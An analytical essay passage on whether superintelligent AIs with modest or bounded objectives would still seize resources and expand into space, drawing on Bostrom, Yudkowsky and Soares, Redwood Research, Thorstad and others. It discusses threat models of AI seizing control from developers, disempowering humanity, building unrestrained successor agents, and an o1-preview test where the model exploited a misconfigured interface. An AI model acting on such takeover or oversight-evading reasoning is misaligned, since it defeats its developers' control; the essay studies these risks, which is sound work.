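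Only a loss of utility that recurs with every unit would restrain this AI. A strong one-off reluctance to leave the Earth, worth 1,000 in utility, wouldn't stop it, because it expects to gain 220,000 by leaving. Nor would fear of wrecking the Earth, since the most it could lose there is 0.9. In reality, the loss per unit probably wouldn't stay constant. Practice might make mining safer, while more distant material might be harder to use.

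### Is one unsatisfied objective enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think that a superintelligence would probably never have enough. They illustrate this with human preferences in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page on the If Anyone Builds It website. A diver whose scuba gear fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough air don't stockpile oxygen canisters. The same people might keep improving the world for as long as they could see easy ways to do it. That insatiable wish makes their preferences as a whole insatiable, even though their wish for oxygen can be satisfied.

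Applied to an AI, the argument has four premises, the last of them mostly implicit:

1. The AI has many preferences and acts on their total.
2. At least one of them is never completely satisfied.
3. The satisfied ones have no further use for resources.
4. Taking more resources costs the AI less, by its own standards, than it gains from them.

If an AI had satisfied all but one of its preferences, it would use everything left over for that one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that could satisfy most of its preferences with the energy of a single nuclear power plant, and argue that one unsatisfied preference would still make it want the rest of the universe. They add that an endless wish for certainty or for better defences would have the same effect.

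In the worked example, all four premises are true when the cost is zero or 0.000001. At 0.001, the first three are still true but the fourth is false. The AI would still like more decimals of pi, but not enough to accept that cost. Insatiable preferences therefore don't guarantee that an AI will take everything.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a superintelligence would be very good at reducing the drawbacks of taking more resources. That seems right for accidents, fuel and wear, which would make a difference only if they still outweighed the marginal value of more resources to its most demanding objective. But better engineering wouldn't reduce an AI's dislike of taking things. So their argument is much stronger against an AI that is indifferent to how much it takes than against one that would rather take little.

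The first premise can fail too. An AI might judge its success by whichever of its objectives is doing worst. If its garden can never score more than 1, its total can't either, and it would stop once all its other objectives had reached 1. A committee whose members can veto each other's plans might also leave resources unused. But a trained AI could easily end up with something close to a sum, and the argument would then depend mainly on the second premise, that at least one of the AI's objectives is open-ended. That is a factual claim, and how likely it is to be true is a question for forecasting.

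Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI could have reason to take the Earth even with the whole sky available, contrary to a common hope. They compare this to the situation of chimpanzees. Both species are endangered, although many people care about them and hardly anyone wants them dead, because people want land and timber and can take the chimpanzees' territory while keeping their own. An AI could likewise take both the Earth and everything else. It would give up little by leaving people alone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

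The example shows how small that reason could be. By leaving the Earth its one unit, the AI gives up 0.0001 out of a total of about 220,000. It would accept that loss if it gave the Earth a weight of 0.9, or even 0.001, but if the weight were below 0.0001, it would use the Earth's sunlight to calculate pi.

An AI that could be completely satisfied might still be dangerous, because it might need a whole galaxy first. Even if it needed only a few solar systems, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that its work would begin on Earth, and that the simplest way to start would be to use up the planet's resources. An AI that cared nothing for people would have no reason to choose a slower way.

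### Ceilings and flattening curves

Perhaps no objective is really linear. If the AI in the example didn't care about pi, its only open-ended objective would be virtual worlds, where returns diminish. With no penalty for taking resources, it would still take all of the Sun's output, although the last unit would add less than a ten-billionth to its utility. With a penalty of 0.000001 per unit, it would stop after about 100,000 units and leave more than 99.99% of the output alone. The same penalty made no difference to what the AI took when it also cared about pi.

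If the utility function has a ceiling, the AI would take even less when resources carry a cost. With *y*/(1 + *y*), which keeps rising but never reaches 1, in place of the logarithm, the AI would stop at about 315 units for the same tiny cost. With no cost, it would again take everything because more is always very slightly better, so an objective with a ceiling is not necessarily satiable.

Any sensible utility function must have a ceiling, according to a standard argument. If an AI's had none, someone could offer it a gamble with a one in two chance of an outcome worth 2, a one in four chance of an outcome worth 4, a one in eight chance of an outcome worth 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. The AI would swap any certain outcome for any chance of this gamble, however small. The Continuity condition rules out that preference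 if it applies to gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

Even if this argument is right, it isn't very reassuring, because it shows only that there is a ceiling somewhere. The ceiling might be so high that the AI would approach it only after using a trillion galaxies, in which case its utility would look like a straight line over any range it could reach. A ceiling would keep an AI at home only if it were low compared with the resources available, and the gamble can't establish that.

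Daniel Vallstrom makes a more empirical case in *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox*. He gives "diminishing returns" a stricter meaning than economists do. In economics it is usually enough that each unit adds less than the last. Vallstrom objects that this would include *x* − 1/*e*ˣ, which is almost indistinguishable from a straight line once *x* is more than about 5. On his definition, a function *f* has diminishing returns if

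$$f \in O(x^{1/n}) \quad \text{for every positive whole number } n.$$

This means that for every root of *x*, whether the square root, the cube root or the millionth root, *f* grows no faster than some multiple of that root when *x* is large. Logarithms and functions with an upper limit meet this condition, but the square root does not.

Vallstrom takes his definition from computer science, where a task is usually called feasible if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. His test picks out the reverse of an infeasible task, a function *f* that eventually grows more slowly than any root. He proves that if *f* passes, so does *f* raised to any fixed power. For example, a logarithm passes, and so does its fifth power. He concludes that no feasible amount of extra work can make such returns significant again.

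Vallstrom argues that the benefits of material resources often follow a curve of this kind. He cites findings that people's life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of their income, and that wealthy countries gain very little well-being from using more resources. In such conditions, those who share lose little, which favours cooperation. He expects old civilisations and superintelligent AIs to be cooperative, and thinks they would need a good reason to do anything as disruptive as harnessing a whole galaxy. They may never have such a reason if returns always diminish.

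A logarithm doesn't by itself remove the incentive to gain more resources, however. In the worked example, going from one unit for virtual worlds to the Sun's whole output adds about 2.1 to utility. Going from there to a galaxy of 100 billion Suns would add another 2.5. Unless expansion had some drawback, an AI with logarithmic returns would keep doubling its resources for ever. For Vallstrom's AIs the drawback is disruption, which they are reluctant to cause, and his conclusion depends on that reluctance as much as on the logarithm.

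Vallstrom's evidence about well-being also comes from people, whose appetites are limited. An AI that calculates digits of pi has no such limit. Vallstrom replies that AIs which reproduce and compete would be under the same evolutionary pressure to cooperate as living things. That might be true of a crowded population of AIs, but a single superintelligence with no rivals would face little such pressure. He offers all this only as a possibility, and suggests that astronomers look for projects whose returns don't diminish.

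His remark about hard computational problems is more persuasive, because it doesn't depend on psychology. For some puzzles, each extra piece doubles the work of solving them, so an AI with a thousand times as many computers could handle only about ten more pieces. If its objective was to solve the largest possible puzzle of this kind, it would have logarithmic returns whether or not it was cooperative. Calculating digits of pi is different, because the work grows only slightly faster than the number of digits.

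### Minds that are cheap to satisfy

Designers might be able to choose objectives that need very few resources. The term "resource-satiable" comes from Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014), which applies it to some human values as well as to goals that people might give an AI. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) uses the term "inexpensive preferences" instead. It gives the examples of a mind that wants at least fourteen stars to exist and one that wants somebody to press a particular red button at least once. If neither mind had any other preferences, the first would already be satisfied and the second would need only one button press.

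Shulman and Bostrom mainly consider how people could share the world with digital minds that benefit enormously from every extra resource. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving 99.99% to the digital minds and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants the greatest total welfare would think the split about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it might be more than 90% as good as giving humans everything, because a 0.01% share would already make people so rich. For example, 0.01% of the Sun's output is 220,000 times the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

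Bostrom and Shulman later suggested, in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), that everybody should get at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources. If a billion galaxies were within reach, each with 100 billion stars, that would be 100,000 stars per person. Such bargains are so generous because one side's returns from extra resources diminish steeply while the other's hardly diminish. The side with nearly linear returns must still want to compromise or be forced to.

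A designer could also try to protect a satiable objective by multiplying instead of adding. Bostrom suggests a utility function that is roughly

$$U = U_1(1 + \gamma U_2)$$

where *U₁* is the main goal, *U₂* is a satiable goal that scores between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much the second goal counts. If *U₁* is the number of units spent on pi, *U₂* is the health of the Earth and γ is 0.1, then a healthy Earth raises the total by a tenth. The AI would give up about 9% of the Sun's output to keep it healthy, or 200 million units. When it merely added its objectives, it would give up no more than 9,000.

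Bostrom imagines an AI that wants paperclips and controls 100 billion galaxies. It also has a small interest in whether alien AIs have made a certain cheap object, which he calls a cookie. With γ at 0.1, he calculates that the AI would trade away a billion galaxies to raise the share of alien AIs that make cookies by one percentage point. His formula gives about 100 million, but this doesn't change his point that the satiable goal keeps its influence as the AI grows richer, because the goal's value grows with the AI's resources.

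Training can give an AI preferences its developers didn't intend, such as wanting a high score from the program that grades its work. Developers may soon have to deal with some that take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes that developers satisfy these preferences, as long as they haven't caught the AI undermining their control and satisfying them doesn't make it much less useful or more ambitious. It compares these preferences to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure that people can eat without doing either.

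To set the size of the reward, the developers offer the AI a choice on a typical task between a guaranteed reward and a 99% chance of whatever it most wants that they can easily provide, with a neutral outcome otherwise. They adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI is roughly indifferent between the two, then give it that amount on every similar task where it appears to cooperate. They might add a small bonus for good work. For an AI that wants high scores, the reward could be a top score that never affects the version of the model in use.

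An AI paid in this way could lose its payment by trying to seize control. If all its unintended preferences are cheap to satisfy, it should try only if it thinks its chance of success is greater than 0.99 times its confidence that the developers will keep paying. With 90% confidence, the threshold is about 89%. Redwood Research hopes that a satisfied AI would also do more honest work on tasks that are hard to check, because it would no longer be trying to get a high score.

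Under the allocation rule, this proposal could lead an AI to put a larger share of its effort into seeking power. Redwood gives the example of an AI whose motivation is 90% preferences that take few resources to satisfy and 10% ambition for power. Once the developers satisfy those preferences, nearly all of the AI's remaining effort goes towards power, just as the AI in the worked example turned to pi once the Earth was full. The satisfied preferences still restrain it somewhat, since it doesn't want to lose what the developers provide. Even so, developers would need good evidence that the AI had no such ambition before they started satisfying its other preferences, and Redwood admits that this evidence is harder to get than a list of those preferences. Satisfied AIs might also become lazy, although developers could test for that.

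It may be hard to find out which of an AI's wishes would take little to satisfy. When Redwood's author tested the idea on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a $50 donation to charity as the guaranteed payment, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly picked the donation in one attempt and refused to choose in the other. The author doubts that such denials are reliable, since a model may think its developers would disapprove of the preferences.

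Redwood Research intends the proposal for AIs that can't yet overpower their developers, and warns that it won't work indefinitely as AIs become more capable. An ASI that estimated a 99.9% chance of successfully seizing control would be above the 99% threshold even if it trusted the developers completely, so it might seize control just to secure its top score.

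## Why modest objectives might still lead to expansion

An AI could take over the world just to protect its top score. Omohundro and Bostrom think that almost any objective could have a similar effect, because matter and energy help with nearly everything. If they are right, even an objective that seems to need very few resources could lead an AI to expand into space.

### The argument and its qualifications

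The argument has four premises:

1. Future: the AI's objective depends on what happens later, not only on the present moment.
2. Usefulness: more resources would make the AI more likely to achieve the objective, or let it achieve more of it.
3. Cost: the AI can get those resources at a cost that is acceptable by its own standards.
4. Permission: none of the AI's other objectives or side constraints stops it from taking them.

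If all four premises are true, the AI will take more resources. Nearly all resources are beyond the Earth, so it will eventually leave, and it will keep expanding as long as the premises hold for the next asteroid or star.

Bostrom argues that extra resources would be useful because mature technology could turn basic matter and energy into almost anything, including faster computers, spare equipment and defences. He also argues that they would be easy to acquire with self-copying probes. Once an AI had built and launched one that worked, it could claim more territory with little further effort, so even a small benefit might make expansion worthwhile.

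He also qualifies the argument. An AI with a very limited goal could pursue resources without limit, he writes, "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". Expansion may not be worthwhile for an AI whose space technology uses too many resources, and rivals may already have taken everything if it starts late. If it doesn't know whether other superintelligences exist, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acting "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". Even an AI with no rivals might decline to develop a technology because it had promised not to, because one of its objectives ruled it out, or because the technology could threaten its own stability.

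Even an impatient AI might expand into space. If it cared much less about each century than the one before, it would see almost no value today in a star it could reach in 100 million years. But Bostrom argues that it would care equally little about the resources needed to launch a probe around that time, so the launch can still be worthwhile. He allows that a very impatient AI might never invest in developing probes.

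### A formal model

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of this argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into *n* regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the AI shares out its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources or produce new ones. To represent space travel, a modeller can make the AI's actions in a distant region useless until it has the resources for the journey. The AI chooses the plan with the highest total utility at the end:

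$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} U_i(s_i)$$

where *sᵢ* is the final state of region *i*. The AI is indifferent to a region if *Uᵢ* is the same for every state the region could be in.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back all the resources it borrows and also produces some new ones. Their example is a set of solar panels, which eventually repay the energy used to make them. They prove three theorems about cheap lunches that need only resources the AI can spare:

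- If the AI is indifferent to a region with a cheap lunch, at least one of its best plans extracts resources there.
- If those resources would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, all of its best plans do so.
- If it does care about the region, all of its best plans still do so, provided that the gain elsewhere is greater than the difference between the region's best and worst states.

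For example, if the best and worst states of a forest differ by 5 in utility, and using the forest's resources elsewhere would add 6, the AI will extract something from the forest. The theorems don't determine how much, and a single solar panel in a clearing would be enough to satisfy them.

A toy example called the Bit Universe shows how far the extraction can go. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The AI can burn a 0 or a 1 for a unit of energy, which permanently turns it into an X, and it can use a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions contain enough 0s, it burns every bit, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. In the regions it cares about, it turns as many bits as it can into 1s and burns the leftover 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare one region to the part of the universe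 where people live, and conclude that people are unlikely to get what they want, however the AI weights the regions.

However, that AI wants to change many 0s into 1s. If it wanted to change only one, it would need to burn only one other bit. It would then gain and lose nothing by burning the rest, so we couldn't use the model to predict whether it would.

The model also assumes that the regions affect each other only through the AI's resources, that the AI maximises perfectly, and that it is outside the world it acts on. The most important assumption for modest objectives is that the result of every action is certain. This lets an AI in the Bit Universe know when it has finished, whereas a real AI would always have some doubt about whether it had.

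### The AI that wants one car to be red

Suppose an AI's only objective is that a particular car should be red, with a utility of 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. After the AI paints the car, its camera might still be faulty, the paint might fade, or a neighbour might repaint the car blue. So it could buy a second camera and a better lock, then a thousand cameras and a bunker, then enough computers to look for threats that nobody has thought of. Bostrom has a similar example of an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it checks the number repeatedly and gathers more resources for further checks as long as no other action has a higher expected utility.

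Raising the chance of success from *p* to *q* adds *q* − *p* to the expected utility, so the AI can never gain more than the doubt it has left:

| Chance of success before | Chance of success after | Gain, as a share of the objective's value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.099 |
| 0.999 | 1 − 10⁻⁶ | just under a thousandth |
| 1 − 10⁻⁶ | 1 − 10⁻⁹ | just under a millionth |
| 1 − 10⁻⁹ | 1 − 10⁻¹² | just under a billionth |

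The last step adds 0.000000000999. If it costs more than that, the AI stops.

An AI that cares only about a car's colour wouldn't mind using up money, asteroids or galaxies. It would object only to a risk to that colour. Perhaps launching self-copying probes carries a one in a hundred million chance that a faulty copy will come back and dismantle the car. That risk is ten times the possible gain, so the AI wouldn't launch them. If it could make the probes a hundred times safer, the risk would be a tenth of the possible gain, and it would launch them.

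If the AI also slightly disliked taking things, it would be much easier to keep from expanding. Once its doubt had fallen to one in a billion, a one-off reluctance worth a millionth of the car's value would be enough to stop it. A one-off reluctance would not stop the AI that wanted decimals of pi, because that AI had far too much to gain.

On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they expect an ASI to want to "claim all of the stars as resources", and they suggest an endless wish for certainty as one motive. They seem right about that motive if the AI values certainty for its own sake, so that each extra nine in 0.999... is worth as much as the last. But the red-car AI wants certainty only for the sake of the car, so each extra nine is worth a tenth as much as the one before.

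Doubt gives an AI a reason to expand only to the extent that more resources would reduce that doubt. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence might think there was a significant chance that it was living in a simulation. If it put that chance at 1%, it could never be 99.9% sure that there was a real red car. But if no telescope could settle the matter, this doubt would give it no reason to build telescopes.

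The length of time matters much more. If the car has to be red only at noon tomorrow, the AI has no use for resources after that. But if the car must stay red for a billion years and a single lapse would ruin everything, a risk of one in a billion each year adds up to a 63% chance of failure. Reducing the annual risk to one in a trillion would lower that chance to 0.1%, a gain of more than 60% of the objective's value, and the AI would give up a great deal to achieve it. If the AI merely wanted as many red days as possible and could always repaint the car, it would lose only an afternoon with each lapse, and most of the incentive would disappear.

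### Objections to the premises

The Future premise is often taken to imply that an AI will protect its objective from change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require this, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take the means to a goal it still has. Even if they are right, an AI that ranks plans by how long the car stays red would give a low rank to any plan in which it lost interest in the car, and so would avoid the change.

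Other critics focus on Usefulness. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account in the literature supports the dangerous conclusion. For the red car, at least, we can say that resources promote the objective if they make success more likely. But then even an increase of a trillionth of a percentage point counts as promotion, and showing that resources would help a little doesn't show that an AI would go to any trouble to get them.

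In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance and preserving its desires. It would also tend to keep its options open, but Gallow doesn't think this amounts to seeking power. The red-car AI buys a second camera to leave less to chance, so Gallow's result gives the argument some support. But an agent could have this bias without going as far as building a bunker, let alone expanding to another star.

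Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic. He defines power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about, and he also considers agents with random goals. He proves that if one option offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, such an agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it, and would accept some small risk of a bad outcome to get it. For the red-car AI in the last row of the table, the largest acceptable risk of losing the car is just under one in a billion.

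In most real choices, each option allows some things that the other rules out. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can then predict what agents with random goals will choose. To adapt his example, imagine ten possible outcomes and two kinds of power. One lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table shows the agent's chance of a good outcome:

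| | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nine outcomes are good and one is bad | 100% | 92% |
| One outcome is good and nine are bad | 11% | 25% |

Once the car is red, the red-car AI resembles the agent in the top row. Nearly every future satisfies its objective, and it only needs to prevent the few in which someone repaints the car. Securing the car would therefore be more useful to it than gaining control of the Galaxy.

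Trying to avoid this problem by counting possibilities creates other problems. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved, roughly, that most ways of assigning rewards favour actions that leave more states within reach. An AI that is switched off stays in one state for ever, so most reward functions favour staying on. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the AI can enter but never leave. By the same reasoning, most AIs would now choose Dreamland. Perhaps a clever AI would notice that Dreamland's states are all much alike, but in that case the number of states is not a good guide to its behaviour. The same method could predict expansion if we counted stars, or a retreat into virtual worlds if we counted simulations.

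The Cost premise is hard to assess in general terms. Gallow remarks that if we defined power as the ability to pursue our ends without incurring costs, it would be valuable by definition, but we would have learned nothing. Tarsney replies that such idealised results can still be informative. He thinks that nearly absolute power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, except those that face high costs or already have excellent prospects without it. The second exception surely covers an AI that is 99.9999999% certain of its red car.

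Thorstad's main objection is to Permission. He distinguishes the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that it will go as far as permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) applies this distinction to Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model. Thorstad finds it unsurprising that an AI that cares nothing for people would treat them badly, and compares this to grinding coffee beans. If the AI does care, the outcome depends on the weights, which the model takes as given, and designers could give the human region a large one. They could also add side constraints, or multiply the utility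 of each action by the estimated probability that people would not judge it a moral catastrophe.

A large weight might not be enough, since the AI in the Bit Universe also rearranges the regions it values most, filling them with 1s when their inhabitants might have preferred the 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect an AI's preferences to be largely independent of ours, but Thorstad is right that their theorems don't show this. His own evidence is also limited. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This suggests that a language model can recognise such a plan as wrong, but not that a superintelligence would care.

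Thorstad's objections are also stronger against the disempowerment of humanity than against expansion into space. An AI with his scruples wouldn't rob a bank, but it might see nothing wrong with dismantling an uninhabited asteroid. It would stay on Earth for moral reasons only if it objected to disturbing lifeless rock or to taking resources that people might want later.

### Whether restraint would last

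If a slight dislike of taking things is enough to stop a modest AI from expanding, developers might train one to be easily satisfied. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would work. They accept that training could produce a language model that talks and acts like a lazy person. But they predict that its laziness would be superficial, and wouldn't survive the further training needed to make the AI capable of curing cancer, or the changes a superintelligence would make to itself. They also expect companies to avoid lazy AIs because hard-working ones are more profitable.

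Their case rests partly on an analogy with a very lazy person, who seems harmless until he can create a tireless servant to do all his work. Even someone who didn't much mind working might find it just as easy to build the servant. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same problem for "satisficing", the economist Herbert Simon's idea of accepting any plan that is good enough. If the red-car AI will accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success, it could paint the car and stop, or it could build a second AI that tries as hard as possible to keep the car red. Both plans meet the threshold, so the rule gives the AI no reason to prefer the first.

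Yudkowsky and Soares's central reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler and more stable basis for planning than pushing it a little, but not too much, and never building anything that pushes harder. In their view, training would tend to find the simpler structure, and an AI that modified itself would tend to keep it. They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem but cite no particular result on the page, so it is best read as a prediction by experienced researchers.

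Hägele and colleagues point out that language models aren't optimisers by default, which is some evidence against this argument. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that companies are working hard to make them optimisers.

The difficulty probably also depends on what else the AI wants. The AI that wanted decimals of pi would have a strong reason to look for a way round any restraint, while the red-car AI would have less than a billionth to gain. But the second AI that it builds might not share its restraint, and such an accident doesn't require a strong motive. A dislike of taking things would reliably keep an AI at home only if the AI also disliked its creations taking things.

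## Objectives confined to the Earth

Instead of training an AI to dislike taking things, designers could give it an Earth-bound objective, one that concerns only what happens on or to the Earth. Suppose they tell an ASI to stabilise the climate. Whether it would ever leave the planet depends on the details of the instruction, which designers could limit in at least four ways:

| Limit on | Example of an instruction |
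|---|---|
| Place | Keep the Earth's average temperature steady. Nothing that happens elsewhere counts. |
| Time | Keep it steady until 2100. Nothing that happens later counts. |
| Degree | Keep it within half a degree of the target, with a probability of at least 99%. |
| Permitted actions | Keep it as steady as possible, using only the controls of these carbon-capture plants. |

### Would the climate AI leave?

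An AI that cares only about what happens on the Earth could still act in space. The Earth absorbs an average of about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre of its surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps roughly another 4, so the AI could cancel that warming by blocking about 1.7% of the sunlight. It might do this with a sunshade in space, which would need an area of more than 2 million square kilometres, larger than Mexico. To avoid lifting so much material off the Earth, the AI might well make the shade from an asteroid. It also wouldn't object to dismantling a whole planet, such as Mercury, because its objective gives no weight to what happens there.

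The Sun is also getting brighter, by roughly 1% every hundred million years, so an AI with no deadline would have to keep enlarging the shade. It would have much less use for other stars, because a base at Alpha Centauri wouldn't help it control the weather on Earth, though it would add a little certainty of the kind that the red-car AI wanted. The AI might need another star only when the Sun starts to swell into a red giant, in about five billion years.

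A deadline of 2100 would rule out other stars almost completely. The nearest is about 4.2 light years away, so a probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to reach it, and anything it made there would take another 42 to come back. The Moon and the asteroids are close enough that the AI could still use them. Steep discounting has a similar effect. If a result loses 10% of its value for each year the AI has to wait, then after the 84-year round trip it is worth about a seven-thousandth of what it would be worth today.

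An AI whose objective ends in 2100 would have no reason to care what happens afterwards. It might cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. These fall out within a year or two, so once the AI stopped spraying, much of the warming they had offset would return within a decade or so. It might also speed up its work with self-copying machines that have no off switch. Those machines could then spread through the solar system, even though neither the AI nor anyone else wanted them to.

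A limit on degree helps only if the standard is easy to meet. An AI could probably keep the temperature within half a degree for a century without leaving the Earth. To be 99% sure of doing so for a billion years, it would have to keep the risk of failure below about one in 100 billion each year, and it might have to heavily defend the solar system to achieve that.

A limit on permitted actions is the only one of the four that directly addresses leaving the Earth. The chess program Stockfish can beat any human, but it chooses only among legal moves, so hacking its opponent's computer is not among its options. Similarly, an AI that could only adjust the controls of some carbon-capture plants might run them very well but would never launch anything. If the plants were too small for the job, however, the designers might let the AI order parts, hire contractors and write to governments, and it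 could then also ask somebody to build a rocket.

### Whether designers could build such limits

Even if a useful AI must maximise some utility function, it won't necessarily want as much of the universe as it can get. A common argument for expecting ASIs to expand relies on the claim that any AI that maximises a utility function will want this, but designers could build one that doesn't. For example, they could base an AI on what a climate planner with no restraint would do. If the planner's actions would involve no launches, the AI gets a score of 1 for doing the same thing. Otherwise, it gets a score of 1 for doing nothing. This AI maximises a utility function and never leaves Earth, and it does as well as the planner whenever the planner would have stayed on Earth.

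It is harder to say whether anyone would build an AI like this. Designers would have to build the unrestrained planner first, so that the restrained AI could be trained to copy it. If the planner were about as capable as a person, the main drawback might be the expense of a second training run. If it were superintelligent, the designers would already have created what they were worried about.

Businesses have reasons to want limited AI agents. A company that asks an AI to fix its software doesn't want it to rent a thousand servers or take over a rival. Even an AI that shared the company's values might miscalculate, and employers limit what junior staff can spend partly for the same reason. These reasons probably weaken as AI approaches superintelligence, because people will want to give it broader authority and will find it harder to tell whether it is respecting its limits.

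Yudkowsky is much less hopeful in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also expects training to produce at least one goal that isn't limited in space, time or effort, because such limits would need extra mechanisms.

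The chess engine Stockfish is a useful example for both sides. Yudkowsky points out that it contests every pawn though it has no passion for winning, and that a version that played equally well but gave away pawns when it could still win without them wouldn't be simpler to build. He expects the same of AIs that solve difficult problems. But Stockfish has never done anything outside the chessboard. Its designers controlled its list of moves, so they could keep it there without making it play less relentlessly.

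Most useful work doesn't come with a list of possible actions. Yudkowsky describes a security test of OpenAI's o1-preview that required the model to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. The program failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control interface that someone had left open by mistake, and used it to start a new copy of the program that printed the text. OpenAI reported that the barriers around the test environment had held. The model did only what the software allowed, but this was more than its testers had in mind. An ASI told not to launch rockets might similarly find another way to reach space, perhaps by building an electromagnetic catapult on a mountain.

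Designers could also try to limit how hard an AI pursues its objective. A satisficing AI, which accepts any result that is good enough, could still build a second AI that keeps seeking better ones. In 2016 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed an alternative called quantilising. The AI starts with the plans that a trusted source, such as a group of human engineers, might propose. It ranks them by their expected results and picks at random from, say, the top 1%.

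This gives a precise guarantee. Suppose the engineers would propose self-copying probes one time in a million. Discarding all but the top 1% of plans can make any remaining plan at most a hundred times more likely, so the AI will choose probes at most one time in 10,000. In general, for a top fraction *q*,

$$P(\text{AI picks a bad plan}) \le \frac{P(\text{engineers propose a bad plan})}{q}$$

The guarantee weakens as designers ask more of the AI. To get a plan that the engineers would think of only one time in a million, the designers would have to set *q* to one millionth, and then every plan the AI considered might involve probes. Even with *q* at 1%, an AI that made 10,000 separate choices could have a 63% chance of picking probes at least once.

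An impact penalty instead subtracts utility for each way in which the world differs from how it would have been if the AI had done nothing. For a climate AI, a stable climate would itself be an enormous difference, so the designers would have to exempt it, but the penalty would still apply to its consequences. For example, fewer people would die in heatwaves, and the AI could lower its penalty by making sure that as many people died in some other way. If the penalty counted only changes on Earth, it would also give the AI a reason to expand into space, because the AI could avoid the penalty for a factory in Nevada by building it on the Moon.

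Designers can also shorten an AI's horizon by changing how they train it. Under MONA, a method from Google DeepMind, the AI earns reward for the immediate result of each step and for a supervisor's opinion of whether the step will be useful later. It gains nothing from a trick that succeeds ten steps later, unless the supervisor approves of the early steps. But this limits the AI's foresight to about that of its supervisor. In managing the climate, which responds over decades, designers would lose much of the benefit of a superintelligence and would be tempted to lengthen the horizon again.

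### The case that advanced minds stay at home

Some astronomers and astrobiologists think advanced minds might not expand even if nobody restricted them. Most are trying to explain why we see no aliens, so they usually write about whole civilisations.

In May 2026 the astrophysicist Sergey Popov published an argument in Russian for why civilisations might not settle the Galaxy. As Ivliev summarises it, civilisations become so complex that they hand more of their biggest decisions to AI, and a rational AI would advise against settling the Galaxy if people wanted to do it mainly for prestige, romance or other irrational reasons. Ivliev finds an early form of this idea in a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who suggested that the technology needed to expand into space could change people's reasons for doing so.

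Popov's argument seems right about an AI that advises people on what they would want after careful thought. Such an AI could reasonably ask what anybody would gain from a flag on a planet 50,000 light years away. But if Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is true, a machine could value flags for their own sake, and would then be rational to plant as many as it could. Popov's argument also doesn't apply to an AI that wants other stars for energy rather than prestige.

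Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, and the astrophysicist Mario Livio attribute our expectation that aliens will be expansionist to natural selection. In *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It* (Scientific American, 2024), they argue that electronic minds would instead evolve by design, so they need not be aggressive or expansionist and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives" for a billion years.

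However, Rees and Livio don't expect electronic minds to spend those years on the surface of the planet where their biological ancestors lived, because such minds need neither water nor air and might prefer zero gravity for building very large objects. Their civilisation would move into deep space and then stop growing. Rees and Livio also predict that we won't be able to understand such minds' motives, so the contemplative life is better read as a possibility than as a forecast.

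Natural selection might also return. It occurs whenever things copy themselves with inherited differences and some of those differences lead to more copies. If an ASI sent out self-copying probes and a few had a fault that made them copy faster, the faulty ones would eventually outnumber the rest. The ASI could guard against this by checking every copy against the original, or by never making copies. So Rees and Livio's argument works best for a single mind that stays undivided. Even without an inherited urge to spread, such a mind might expand to gain resources for some other goal.

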